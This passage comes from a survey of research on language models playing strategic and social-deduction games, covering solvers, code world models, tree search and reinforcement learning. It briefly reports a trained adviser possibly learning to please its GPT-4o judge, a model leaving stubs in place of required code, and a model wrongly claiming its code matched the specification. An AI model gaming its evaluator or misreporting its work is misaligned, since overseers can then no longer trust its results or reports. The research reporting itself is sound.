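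Averaging strategies raises additional difficulties when they are written in words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, had a model write a strategy for each player in 13 games and negotiations. In every round, the model summarised all of a player's earlier strategies into one, then wrote the best reply it could to the summaries of the other players' strategies. After four rounds, a summary of each player's strategies became the final answer.

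The resulting strategies scored 0.533 on average in a tournament, only slightly above the 0.500 for strategies from a single prompt, but they were harder to exploit. When an attacker had ten rounds to revise its strategy against them, their lowest score averaged 0.421, compared with 0.355 for the single prompt. A version that replied only to the others' latest strategies scored 0.374.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma was an exception. The version without averaging soon settled on defecting every time, which no opponent can exploit, and its lowest score was 0.47, against 0.13 with averaging. Excluding that game, the averages would be about 0.45 with averaging and 0.37 without. In fictitious play, the average of "play Rock", "play Paper" and "play Scissors" is to play each a third of the time, but a written summary of three bargaining plans has no such exact meaning. Shen and colleagues leave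 open whether their procedure converges to an equilibrium.

Kang's proposed agent avoids averaging by guessing the opponent's whole strategy and planning against that guess. It draws the guess from a fixed menu, choosing each strategy with a probability equal to its belief that the opponent is using it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss from acting on a single guess is at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. With a belief of 80% in one strategy and 20% in another, that limit is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. With 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

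A sampling model can in principle meet this guarantee, but the conditions are demanding. The opponent's real strategy must be on the menu, and the play must reveal it or at least rule out every strategy that calls for a different plan. In the experiments, Kang could write a menu that met these conditions. The model then had to name the opponent's strategy, and software tried out the possible plans against that strategy and chose the best one.

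## What is gained when a program outside the model does the strategic work?

In opponent simulation, the program's only strategic task was to compare simulated profits and pick a message. Other researchers leave much more of the strategy to software. The model translates a conversation or rulebook into a form a program can calculate with, and the program decides what to do.

### A conversation as a game tree

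In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had two language models trade fruit, schedule a meeting or debate a topic. A program can't search through every possible sentence, so the researchers treated instructions to the model as the moves. In the fruit game, an instruction sets the tone of the next message: calm, assertive, submissive or "any". In the other two games, it names a day to propose or a style of argument. The model then writes a message that follows the instruction. When the conversation ends, another model reads it and works out each player's payoff.

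The result is a tree with a branch for each instruction at each turn and payoffs at the tips. A solver, meaning a program that computes an equilibrium, then uses an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to play the game against itself many times. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for each instruction of how much better that instruction would have done than the solver's current mix. It then picks instructions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 3 for assertive, 1 for calm and −2 for submissive, it next uses assertive 75% of the time, calm 25% and submissive never. The final strategy is an average over all the repetitions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker for trading fruit, which isn't such a game.

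A debater that followed the solver against an unguided model gained 0.106 on average, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The gains were 0.037 in the meeting game and 0.038 in the fruit game. Once both players followed the solver, neither could gain much by doing something else.

Four tones are too few options for a negotiator, so Gemp and colleagues also used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that adds new options. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, PSRO might start with Rock as the only option. The best response to Rock is Paper, so PSRO adds Paper. The equilibrium between Rock and Paper is to play Paper, and the best response to that is Scissors, so PSRO adds Scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new move improves on it.

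In the fruit game, the language model proposed new instructions. The program scored each one against the current equilibrium and added the best to the menu. Over three rounds, the program added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

The system still relies on the language model to write messages in a chosen tone and to score the payoffs, and it does neither reliably. When the researchers asked a model to identify the tone of messages in the fruit game, it named the intended tone 43% of the time, while guessing would be right 33% of the time. For "submissive", the tone that the solver at first preferred, the figure was 17%. The solver can tolerate some of these errors because it only needs an instruction to have a predictable effect on the payoff, whatever the message sounds like. Errors in the payoffs are more serious, because the solver optimises for the payoffs it is given even when they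 are wrong. In tests on scripted conversations about meetings, the larger scoring model got the sign of the payoff wrong 12% of the time. In one fruit negotiation that had ended without a deal, it invented a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries and then valued the blueberries at the wrong player's price.

### Turning a rulebook into a program

Board and card games avoid the scoring problem because their rules determine the result. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five randomly played games. Gemini then wrote a "code world model", a Python program that lists the legal moves in any position, works out the next position after a move, shows each player what they are allowed to see, and gives the payoffs at the end.

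A language model that acts as the simulator may answer the same question differently each time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that executable code gives the same transition every time, and that people can inspect and test it. Lehrach and colleagues automatically turned every move in recorded games into a test of whether the program produced the same next position, legal moves and reward. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and rewrote the code, up to 500 times. Connect Four took two calls to Gemini, a new chess-like game took about five, and gin rummy still had not passed after 500.

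For games with hidden cards, Gemini also had to write a function that takes what a player has seen and generates a full history of the game, including the deal, that could have led to it. In a poker game with only a Jack, a Queen and a King, for example, a player who holds the King knows that the opponent has the Jack or the Queen, so the generated history must give the opponent one of those cards. The test replays this history through the game program and checks that the player would have seen the same things.

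This test checks whether a hidden card is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose the opponent bets twice as often with a Queen as with a Jack. A bet should then raise the probability of a Queen from 1/2 to 2/3, yet a function that returns each card half the time passes the test. Inferring an opponent's hand from their betting is a large part of poker, and this procedure doesn't ensure that the program does it.

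### How tree search chooses a move

Once the rules are in code, a program can try moves and compute their results. The simplest search lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards. On the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is best for the opponent, and on its own turns it picks the move that leads to the best result for itself. This is practical for tic-tac-toe, but in Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns, there are up to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, ways to play the next ten moves.

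Monte Carlo tree search examines a sample of these instead. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the search has tried before. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and plays random moves until the game ends. It then adds the result to the record of every position along the way. To decide which move to follow, the search uses the same idea as the upper confidence bound algorithm for choosing buttons. In a common version, each move's score is

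average result + 1.41 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and n is the number that tried this move. If move A has won 6 of 10 simulations and move B has won 1 of 2, A scores 1.30 and B scores 2.07, so the next simulation tries B.

Random moves give only a crude estimate of a position's value, but the estimate improves as the tree grows. Suppose a move wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth. Against random replies, it would win 90% of the time. But the search chooses the opponent's replies with the same formula, scored from the opponent's side, so it tries the tenth reply more and more often and the move's average falls.

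When some cards are hidden, each simulation begins by drawing one of the possible deals. The search pools its records across deals that the player can't tell apart, so its choice of move doesn't depend on cards the player can't see. Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations before every move.

### Who won, and how

The search player then faced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. They played 100 games with each side moving first. The table gives the search player's wins, losses and draws, or its average payoffs for games with points. A player forfeits by making an illegal move or failing to give a valid one.

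| Game | Search player moves first | Search player moves second | Games Gemini forfeited, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No hidden information** | | | |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–95 | 0–0–100 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100–0–0 | 100–0–0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board | 89–10–1 | 93–7–0 | 0 |
| Chess-like game on a 5×5 board | 100–0–0 | 100–0–0 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 100–0–0 | 100–0–0 | 200 |
| **Hidden information** | | | |
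| Bargaining | 8.9 against 3.3 points | 8.8 against 4.7 points | about 1 |
| Leduc poker | −0.03 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Quadranto | 91–8–1 | 75–18–7 | 16 |
| Gin rummy | +120.5 | +123.0 | about 199 |
| Hand of War | 35–56–9 | 33–62–5 | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues accurately summarise the search player as matching or beating Gemini in nine of ten games, but in backgammon, gin rummy and the chess-like game it won almost entirely because Gemini made illegal moves. The players had no list of legal moves, and providing one might have removed much of that advantage without any search. This is clearest in gin rummy, where Gemini's program predicted only about 75% of test transitions correctly and the search player that relied on it lost slightly to an opponent that moved at random.

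The stronger evidence that the search player has better strategy comes from Connect Four, the larger tic-tac-toe, Quadranto and bargaining, because Gemini rarely forfeited those games. The search player lost overall only in Hand of War, partly because of forfeits, which made up 50 of its 118 losses.

The researchers also tried training records that hid the opponent's cards, as a player's own records normally would. The code got worse, but except in gin rummy, the search player still matched or beat Gemini overall. In bargaining, its lead shrank to 7.0 points against 5.9 when it moved first, and to almost nothing when it moved second.

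### Code that passes its tests and still loses

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with GPT-5.4-mini. A search player using the model's code won 29 of 30 games against the same model playing directly. Neither side made an illegal move, so the comparison is cleaner than most of those with Gemini. Writing the code and playing all the games cost about 13 cents.

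He then looked for a program that would pass the tests but play badly. He took Lehrach and colleagues' chess-like game and added a rule that if neither player has won after 100 moves, the one with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of games in random play, because most ended earlier, but about half of the games between two search players.

If the tests come from 40 random games, a program that omits the rule has a probability of (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰, or about 0.36, of passing them all. But a search that treats a long game as a draw puts little value on keeping pieces for the final count. Against a search player with the true rules, a player without the rule averaged 0.404 points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, compared with 0.495 for a player with it. Yet the faulty program was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in play.

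When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the code from incomplete rules, nine of its 20 programs passed the tests, and those nine scored only 0.345. A similar problem may explain a result that Lehrach and colleagues pass over. They write that in the games without hidden information, neither side clearly won when their search player faced one that had the true rules. But in backgammon, by their own figures, their player lost 92 of 100 games when it moved first and 93 when it moved second, even though its code passed 99.93% of test transitions.

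Imitation has trouble for much the same reason, but here the records come from random players, and a good player quickly reaches situations outside those records.

More testing helps find the mistake. With 200 random games, the chance of missing the extra rule falls to 0.6%, and a few games between competent players would probably expose it sooner. Correcting the program is harder. Aguilar Martín showed two sizes of GPT-5.4 records of the rule in action, but neither model added it to the code. He found that his error messages had been cutting off the correct answers, fixed them, and repeated the test. All 12 new programs still lacked the rule. When the rule was written in the prompt, the smaller model coded it correctly on its first attempt.

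Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate rules and don't infer them. The experiment supports the claim about translation better than the claim about inference, because the prompt contained rules that conflicted with the records, and a model might just follow the rules. In one trial, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatches and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". But when Aguilar Martín withheld the rules of the original chess-like game, none of five programs passed the tests, so learning rules from records alone was hard too. Whether the models follow the written rules over the records or can't infer rules, this is a problem for bargaining, where the written rules are usually incomplete.

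Beliefs about hidden facts can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which two players each have a hidden type and must make eight safe moves in a row, then guess each other's type from those moves. About one random game in 65,000 reaches the guessing stage. He wrote a belief function that was correct until that stage and wrong from then on. It made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games but lost all 1,200 matches. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random test games with a game between competent players exposed the error. Beacon is deliberately artificial, but a negotiator's beliefs also matter most near the end, in situations that careless players seldom reach.

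### Smaller models as programmers

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, asked whether a model with only 3 billion weights could learn to write these programs in one attempt, without repeated repairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on example programs for 23 games, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a test suite to compute the reward.

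On seven other games, the trained model's overall test score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, an old model. Much of that score comes from code that compiles and doesn't crash. The trained model's score rose from 8.5% to 14.4% on tests of whether the program followed the rules, and from 3.3% to 5.3% on tests of hidden information. In several programs, it wrote a stub instead of code to reconstruct a hidden history, and commented that the reconstruction was too complex. Serapio and colleagues didn't test whether any of the programs were good enough to play with, and Aguilar Martín's results show that a test score is a poor substitute for doing so.

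The comparison with Lehrach and colleagues suggests that repair matters a great deal, although they also used a much stronger model. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which builds similar programs for games with hidden information, allows up to three rounds of repair, each based on a list of mismatches between the program and recorded play.

### Language models that redesign the solver

Researchers have also asked language models to improve the solver. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, started from the code of a standard version of CFR. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a change, and a program ran the new version on four small games and measured its exploitability, the average amount players could gain by switching to a best response. Versions with low exploitability were more likely to become the starting point for the next change.

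Compared with seven human-designed versions, the resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games and was among the best three in every game. Fourteen of the games were not used in the search, though most of these belonged to the same families as the training games.

Li and colleagues then removed the algorithm's features one at a time and found that three mattered a lot. First, the algorithm leaves its first 500 rounds out when it averages its strategies, since early play is poor. (The tests ran for 1,000 rounds, so a delay of exactly 500 may suit that length.) Second, it shrinks negative regrets quickly. In round 100, it keeps 99.9% of an action's accumulated regret if the total is positive, but only 39% if it is negative, so an action that did badly early on can soon be played again. Third, it adjusts for where the regrets seem to be heading.

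Other features helped mainly on the four training games. When the researchers kept only the three important features, exploitability on the training games was typically about six times higher, but on the test games it was about 24% lower. Gemini's search had partly overfitted the algorithm to the training games, and people had to work out which features were worth keeping. The experiment followed a single run of the search, and there is no proof that the new algorithm always converges.

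Gemini probably took some of its ideas from published work, as earlier algorithms already used discounting and prediction. Thousands of results from actual games could then show which combinations of these ideas worked best, without any change to Gemini's weights. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies this approach more directly to play. In its version of PSRO, the language model writes each new strategy as a readable program, whereas the standard method trains a neural network by reinforcement learning. The model then has to work out how to beat a given mixture of opponents, which is much closer to strategic skill than copying rules into Python.

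### What a solver can't supply

A solver needs a description of who can do what and what each outcome is worth. This can be hard to write even with a complete rulebook, as it is for gin rummy, and in a salary negotiation the candidate doesn't know the employer's real budget or patience. Gemp and colleagues' framework assumes that both players have the same possible payoffs and moves. It also takes a lot of computation. With four tones and six messages there are 4,096 sequences of instructions, and the model has to write out the conversations before the solver can compare them. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with free-form text to future work.

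An equilibrium strategy is also a cautious choice against a weak opponent. Against the rock-paper-scissors partner who favours Rock, for example, a solver would play the equilibrium and give up the gain from always playing Paper. Tree search has a milder form of this limitation because it assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it may reject a trap that this particular opponent would fall into. Exploiting someone's habits requires a model of that person, which the game's code doesn't contain and opponent simulation tries to supply.

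When players have interests in common, an equilibrium may not be a sensible goal. Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in which the players choose the same option and a third in which both choose at random. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the third gives each player an average of only 4.1. A solver can find all three but can't determine which one the partner expects. In Gemp and colleagues' fruit game, the final equilibrium consisted mostly of assertive, angry and enthusiastic messages. When the researchers instead looked for a fair bargain that left neither player worse off than necessary, the solution was to use a calm tone.

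Solvers can still help in games with a lot of talking if there is something definite to calculate. Serapio and colleagues point to Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, where a system reached human-level play with an external strategy engine guiding its language model. Unlike most conversations, Diplomacy has a map, a fixed set of orders and a clear winner.

### Strategic skill or delegation?

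The 29–1 result suggests that GPT-5.4-mini's weakness is in choosing moves. It could write correct rules for Connect Four, so it didn't lose because it misunderstood the game. The winning side added hundreds of simulated games before each move. The gap between knowing the rules and playing well resembles the belief-action gap that Sobotka and colleagues found.

Those simulated games also supply the interaction that static text lacks, but they don't change the model's weights, so without the program the model plays as badly as before. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win at Connect Four, but anyone studying what pretraining teaches would be wrong to credit the model with the program's wins.

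In a small test of the model's own judgement, Lehrach and colleagues asked Gemini to write functions that estimate how good a position is, so that the search wouldn't have to rely on random play. These functions improved results in only two of the ten games, the larger tic-tac-toe and bargaining. Most of the search player's strength therefore came from accurate rules and a lot of calculation.

Knowing what to delegate can be a skill too, but in all of these experiments people decided that the problem was a game, chose the solver and told the model what to write. A fairer test would be to give the model a programming tool and an unfamiliar opponent, without mentioning search, and see whether it builds a simulator when one would help. The test should also include some opponents who never look for the best reply, because a model that trusts its solver completely would miss easy gains against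 them.

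## What does training on interaction add that prompting does not?

Interactive training changes a model's weights, while prompts, simulated opponents and search programs do not. A fair comparison of the two approaches requires giving the same model both kinds of help and testing it on the same games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on games that players win by talking and voting, where searching through legal moves would help little.

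### One model, three remedies

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) collects 22 social games in which the rules alone decide who wins. The new study uses six of them. In each, four to six players form a majority and a minority, and the majority doesn't know who is on which side.

| Game | Used for | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves kill a player each night. Each day, everyone speaks once and votes to execute somebody. |
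| Undercover | Training | Four players describe a secret word, while two others describe a related one. |
| Insider | Training | Players find a word by asking yes/no questions, then vote on who knew it all along. |
| Spyfall | Testing | Players question each other about a location that the spy doesn't know. |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies try to join missions and secretly make them fail. |
| Chameleon | Testing | Players give clues to a word that one of them doesn't know. |

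The main player was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. It played 720 fixed deals (assignments of roles and seats), half in the training games and half in the three games it had never trained on. Its opponents were copies of Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model.

The prompting remedy added a strategy playbook for each game to the prompt. GPT-5 wrote these playbooks after reading records of the untrained model's games, and they worked better than the others the researchers tried.

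The second remedy was to fine-tune Qwen on the winners' turns from the 292 tournament games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma won. This is learning from static text, although the text shows only successful play.

Reinforcement learning then started from the fine-tuned model. The model being trained played one seat, frozen copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma played the other side. Each update used 36 deals, and the model played each deal eight times. Its score for an attempt depended on the results of the other seven. If it won a deal twice, each win counted for about 1.7 and each loss for −0.6, but if it won seven times, each win counted for about 0.4 and the one loss for −2.6. Every turn in an attempt received the same score, so nobody had to judge the quality of individual accusations.

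| Qwen3-4B | Win rate, training games | Win rate, new games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With GPT-5's playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on winners' turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

### What the winners' records taught

Fine-tuning raised the win rate by 23 points on the games in the records and by 1 point on the new games, which is well within chance. Some of what the model learned did carry over to the new games, but not enough to win more of them overall. In Chameleon, where players who know the secret word shouldn't say it aloud, the model said it in 90% of its speeches before fine-tuning and in 28% after. The fine-tuned model also voted for a hidden player more often.

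Self-delusion probably doesn't explain the poor transfer, because the recorded players knew only what their role allowed, and a model in the same role has the same information.

The result also depends on the model. The same fine-tuning raised a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen from 19.7% to 32.5% on the new games, but a 32-billion-parameter version only from 45.8% to 48.3%. The fine-tuning was partly meant to teach the models the required answer format, so the smallest model may have gained more because it had the most to learn about the format.

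The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't fully isolate the effect of interaction, because the amounts of data differ so much. Fine-tuning used 292 games, while reinforcement learning used 51,840 (180 updates of 36 deals, each played eight times). During reinforcement learning, the model also chose its own moves, and losses counted against the moves that led to them. Any of these differences could have produced the extra gain. Fine-tuning on 50,000 recorded wins would be a useful control.

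GPT-5 also wrote playbooks for the new games, using records of those games, whereas reinforcement learning had not included them. Given the playbook's advantage, the trained models' lead of almost 12 points would be impressive if it were reliable.

### How reliable is the gain on new games?

The 54.4% that He and colleagues reported is a favourable figure. It is the main run's best score on the new games, so the test games helped decide when training should stop. When they repeated the run, it reached only 51.4% on the new games after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, which is where the untrained model had started.

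They also ran a lighter version ten times, with half as many games per update. After 240 updates, the ten models won between 40.6% and 50.8% of the new games, averaging 45.8%. All ten beat the fine-tuned model, so some skill transferred, but the average is only 3 points above the playbook's 42.8%. The result is much clearer on the training games, where the ten runs averaged 75% and the repeated main run reached 81.4%.

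Longer training made the main model worse at new games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the new ones. As spies in Resistance, it won 27 of 60 games, down from 52, because it often played a success card on a mission it was supposed to sabotage. When caught as the Chameleon, it guessed the secret word 37% of the time, down from 92%. In one deal where it had earlier guessed "rabbit" correctly, it now wrote "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", which was its own clue. Its speeches in the training games also became more formulaic, and 18% reused a template from another deal, twice the rate of the fine-tuned model.

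The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new opponent on the majority side but not on the hidden side. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in training, the majority side's win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%, about the same gain as against Gemma. The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen. Much of what the model learned about hiding therefore seems to have been specific to Gemma.

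The researchers then entered the models in a tournament of 17 SocialGym games. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-weight model's Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, by 42 points over fine-tuning. That is enough to win about 56% of games against a player who had been its equal. The gain came from the hidden-role games. The other two sizes also improved at bargaining, but none of the three improved significantly at bluffing games or at simple matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. The untrained model was rated 953, compared with 1007 with the playbook, 1017 after fine-tuning and 1060 after reinforcement learning, so the playbook provided about half the gain from reinforcement learning.

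### What the trained players did differently

In Werewolves, one villager is the Seer, who secretly learns each night whether a certain player is a werewolf. The fine-tuned model announced what it had learned in 35% of its speeches as Seer, and the model trained on interaction did so in 63%. Villagers also voted together more often after this training. On the first day, all of them voted for the same werewolf in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 before, and they won 36 of those 37.

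They managed this partly by copying each other. In one game, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who spoke about herself in the third person. All four then voted out a werewolf.

This convention is sensible for a team of identical models but easy to exploit. A werewolf who claimed to be the Seer and made the same speech first might win the villagers' votes. Gemma apparently didn't do this often enough as a werewolf to stop the convention from working.

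When it played on the hidden side, the model accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. A suspicion is harder for other players to disprove than a false statement, which they can check against the record.

### Playing against oneself

A model that trains against one opponent may learn that opponent's weaknesses, as the Gemma results suggest. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the player. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game), and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, receiving a reward of 1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side.

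A win is less informative when it comes from the role with the advantage. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a running average result for each role in each game and subtracting it from the actual result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

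Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly studied whether playing games improves general reasoning. Training through play raised the average score of a base version of Qwen3-4B on eight mathematics and science tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning the same base model on records of 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%, about half the gain. This comparison is better matched than one with 292 games, although it measures test results and not play.

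The researchers also trained the model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against random opponents, while training against fixed language models produced early gains that levelled off. As evidence that self-play remained challenging, they cite the model's win rate of 50 to 52% against a slightly older version of itself throughout training. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half of such games, so the test scores are better evidence.

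*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds cooperation to self-play by training on small versions of Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give useful hints. It also scores each turn by the rewards that come after it, whereas SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same score. A Qwen3-4B model trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and the smallest version of Hanabi improved by 28.7% on a larger poker game and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi.

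The comparison between self-play and training against a fixed opponent shows overfitting most clearly. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against an expert program scored 88.0 when it moved first, compared with 75.3 for a model trained by self-play. In Connect Four, which neither had trained on, it scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games. These zeros probably mean that it no longer gave valid answers, since an invalid move ended the game during training.

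In hidden-role games, He and colleagues found the reverse. Self-play raised the win rate on the training games to 68.6% after 40 updates, as fast as the other methods, without the model ever playing against Gemma. Self-play collapsed near update 90, with the model writing until it ran out of space, and collapsed again after a restart. Training a single seat against Gemma never collapsed in 12 runs. Training every seat on one team against Gemma did equally well on the training games but reached a win rate of only about 47% on the new games.

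One possible reason for the disagreement is that a fixed language model still varies its play. Gemma phrases its accusations differently each time, and a six-player discussion can develop in many ways, so Gemma is much harder to memorise than a tic-tac-toe expert. Self-play can also fail in more ways with six players holding a discussion than with two exchanging short moves.

### Is winning a good enough teacher?

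In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on six hidden-role and deduction games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model controlled one player, and untrained models controlled the rest. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, a game related to Resistance, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. One Night Werewolf and Spyfall showed little sustained improvement. The best results came from Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and see which policies those governments enact. The final reward there was 0.63.

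A win or loss contains little information about any single speech. A villager may identify the werewolf, explain why, and lose because three others vote badly. The training update then makes that good explanation less likely. These errors average out over enough games, but six players and a long conversation add a lot of noise.

So win–loss rewards don't reliably teach social deduction, though He and colleagues got steady gains on their training games with the same kind of reward. Their method reduces the noise by playing each deal eight times, which cancels much of the luck of the deal, and by starting from a model fine-tuned on winners' turns, which already makes sensible moves some of the time. They didn't test which of these matters more.

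Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding parts of the skill separately. In one task, they gave the model part of a game to read and rewarded it for correctly naming the players' hidden sides. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

They then measured how the model's beliefs changed over a game of Werewolf, using a score that penalises both missed werewolves and false accusations. Before training, the model scored 0.42 on the first day, 0.38 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so it did worse as evidence accumulated. After training, it scored 0.53, 0.68 and 0.75. This is direct evidence that training can fix the problem Sobotka and colleagues found in untrained players, whose beliefs failed to keep up with events.

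But naming the werewolves in a transcript is a prediction task. The model's answer doesn't change the transcript, and the right answer is known, so fine-tuning on labelled transcripts might work as well. A player must also persuade others to vote according to its belief. Zhang and colleagues rewarded that separately, by how far the model moved other players' decisions, and found that the gains depended more on the exact reward and setting. They report that combining both kinds of reward in complete games improved play further.

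Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, have a different complaint about win–loss rewards. A model can win at poker with a rule such as "King beats Queen", which is no help outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was (φ, from 0 to 1) and whether it developed from turn to turn (ψ, from −1 to 1). The score for a game became

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where A is SPIRAL's score. Their model solved 20% of the problems in a competition mathematics test, up from 10%, which amounts to three more problems out of 30. They didn't test whether it played better.

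When the model loses and A is −1, the formula oddly gives abstract reasoning (φ = 1) the full penalty and a crude rule (φ = 0) none. So the method makes the model learn more from both wins and losses in which it reasoned abstractly, rather than simply rewarding abstract reasoning. The study also casts some doubt on SPIRAL's transfer to mathematics. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL, the trained model scored 45% on one contest, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas the original researchers had reported a rise from 42% to 62%.

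### When the right answer is available

Interaction matters less when someone can calculate what the player should do. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with two-player zero-sum games. The model had to give equilibrium probabilities for both players. Qwen3.5-9B answered perfectly when a famous game appeared under its usual name. When it saw only an anonymous grid of numbers, at least one of four attempts was close enough to equilibrium in 34% of 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games. Always choosing the action with the best worst case, a rule that takes a few lines of code, succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%, respectively.

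Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered success in 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. The required output was a list of probabilities, with no room for working, so this result doesn't contradict Gandhi and colleagues' success with examples that spelled out the reasoning.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 2×2 and 3×3 games with correct answers computed by a solver. They trained another copy on the same games without answers, using a reward that was higher the less its strategies could be exploited. On 5×5 games, the copy trained on static labels did clearly better, reaching 61%. The other reached 37%, with three runs ranging from 14% to 58%.

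There was a theoretical reason to hope that the reward would do better when the payoffs changed. Two almost identical payoff grids can have very different equilibria, so a small change in payoffs can change the solver's answer a lot. The exploitability of a given pair of strategies, however, changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff. One run with the reward did transfer better to a new kind of payoff, but the advantage disappeared in a repeat test with more games and several runs.

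This shows that a predictor can learn part of strategic play from text if the text contains correct answers to enough varied problems. It doesn't compare static records with interaction, because neither copy had an opponent. Learning from results becomes more attractive in games like Werewolves, where nobody can compute the correct speech for a villager.

Nie, Luo and colleagues also prove that a model learns nothing from self-play if the training program scores the same output as both the first player's and the second player's. A score of 0.4 for one player is −0.4 for the other, so the two updates cancel exactly. SPIRAL avoids this because the two players make different moves, and each move receives only the score of the player who made it.

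### Taking the partner's reaction into account

Ordinary self-play treats the partner as fixed during each update, although the partner will learn from what the model does. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to account for this learning. The term multiplies the effect that a change in the model's play would have on the partner's next update by the effect that the altered update would have on the model's own results.

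Qwen3-14B was trained on two conversation games. In the cooperative one, a speaker names features of an object until the listener can identify it. In the competitive one, an attacker tries to make a defender say a particular word. On seven other games, the model averaged 64.3, compared with 62.1 when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that lacks the extra term. More than half of that small lead came from one game, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

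Fine-tuning on recorded dialogues alone had already brought the average to 61.0. The untrained model's reported average is 51.5, but its seven scores average 57.7. With the corrected figure, static dialogues supplied about half of the total improvement, on games that weren't in the records. This result is more favourable to static text than the hidden-role results with Qwen3-4B.

Researchers can also train only an adviser. In *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small model suggested a strategy before each turn and GPT-4o wrote the dialogue. In a set of difficult social scenarios, the speakers scored 6.3 out of 10 for achieving their goals without advice, 6.5 with an untrained adviser, 6.8 after the adviser was fine-tuned and 7.8 after reinforcement learning with self-play. GPT-4o also judged the results and decided which suggestions to reward, so the adviser may partly have learned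 what GPT-4o rates highly.

### Learning to adapt during a game

All of this training changes the weights between games, but as Riemer and colleagues pointed out, a deployed model must also be able to adapt to a new partner during play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on interaction can produce this ability, and that it can have a surprising effect on cooperation.

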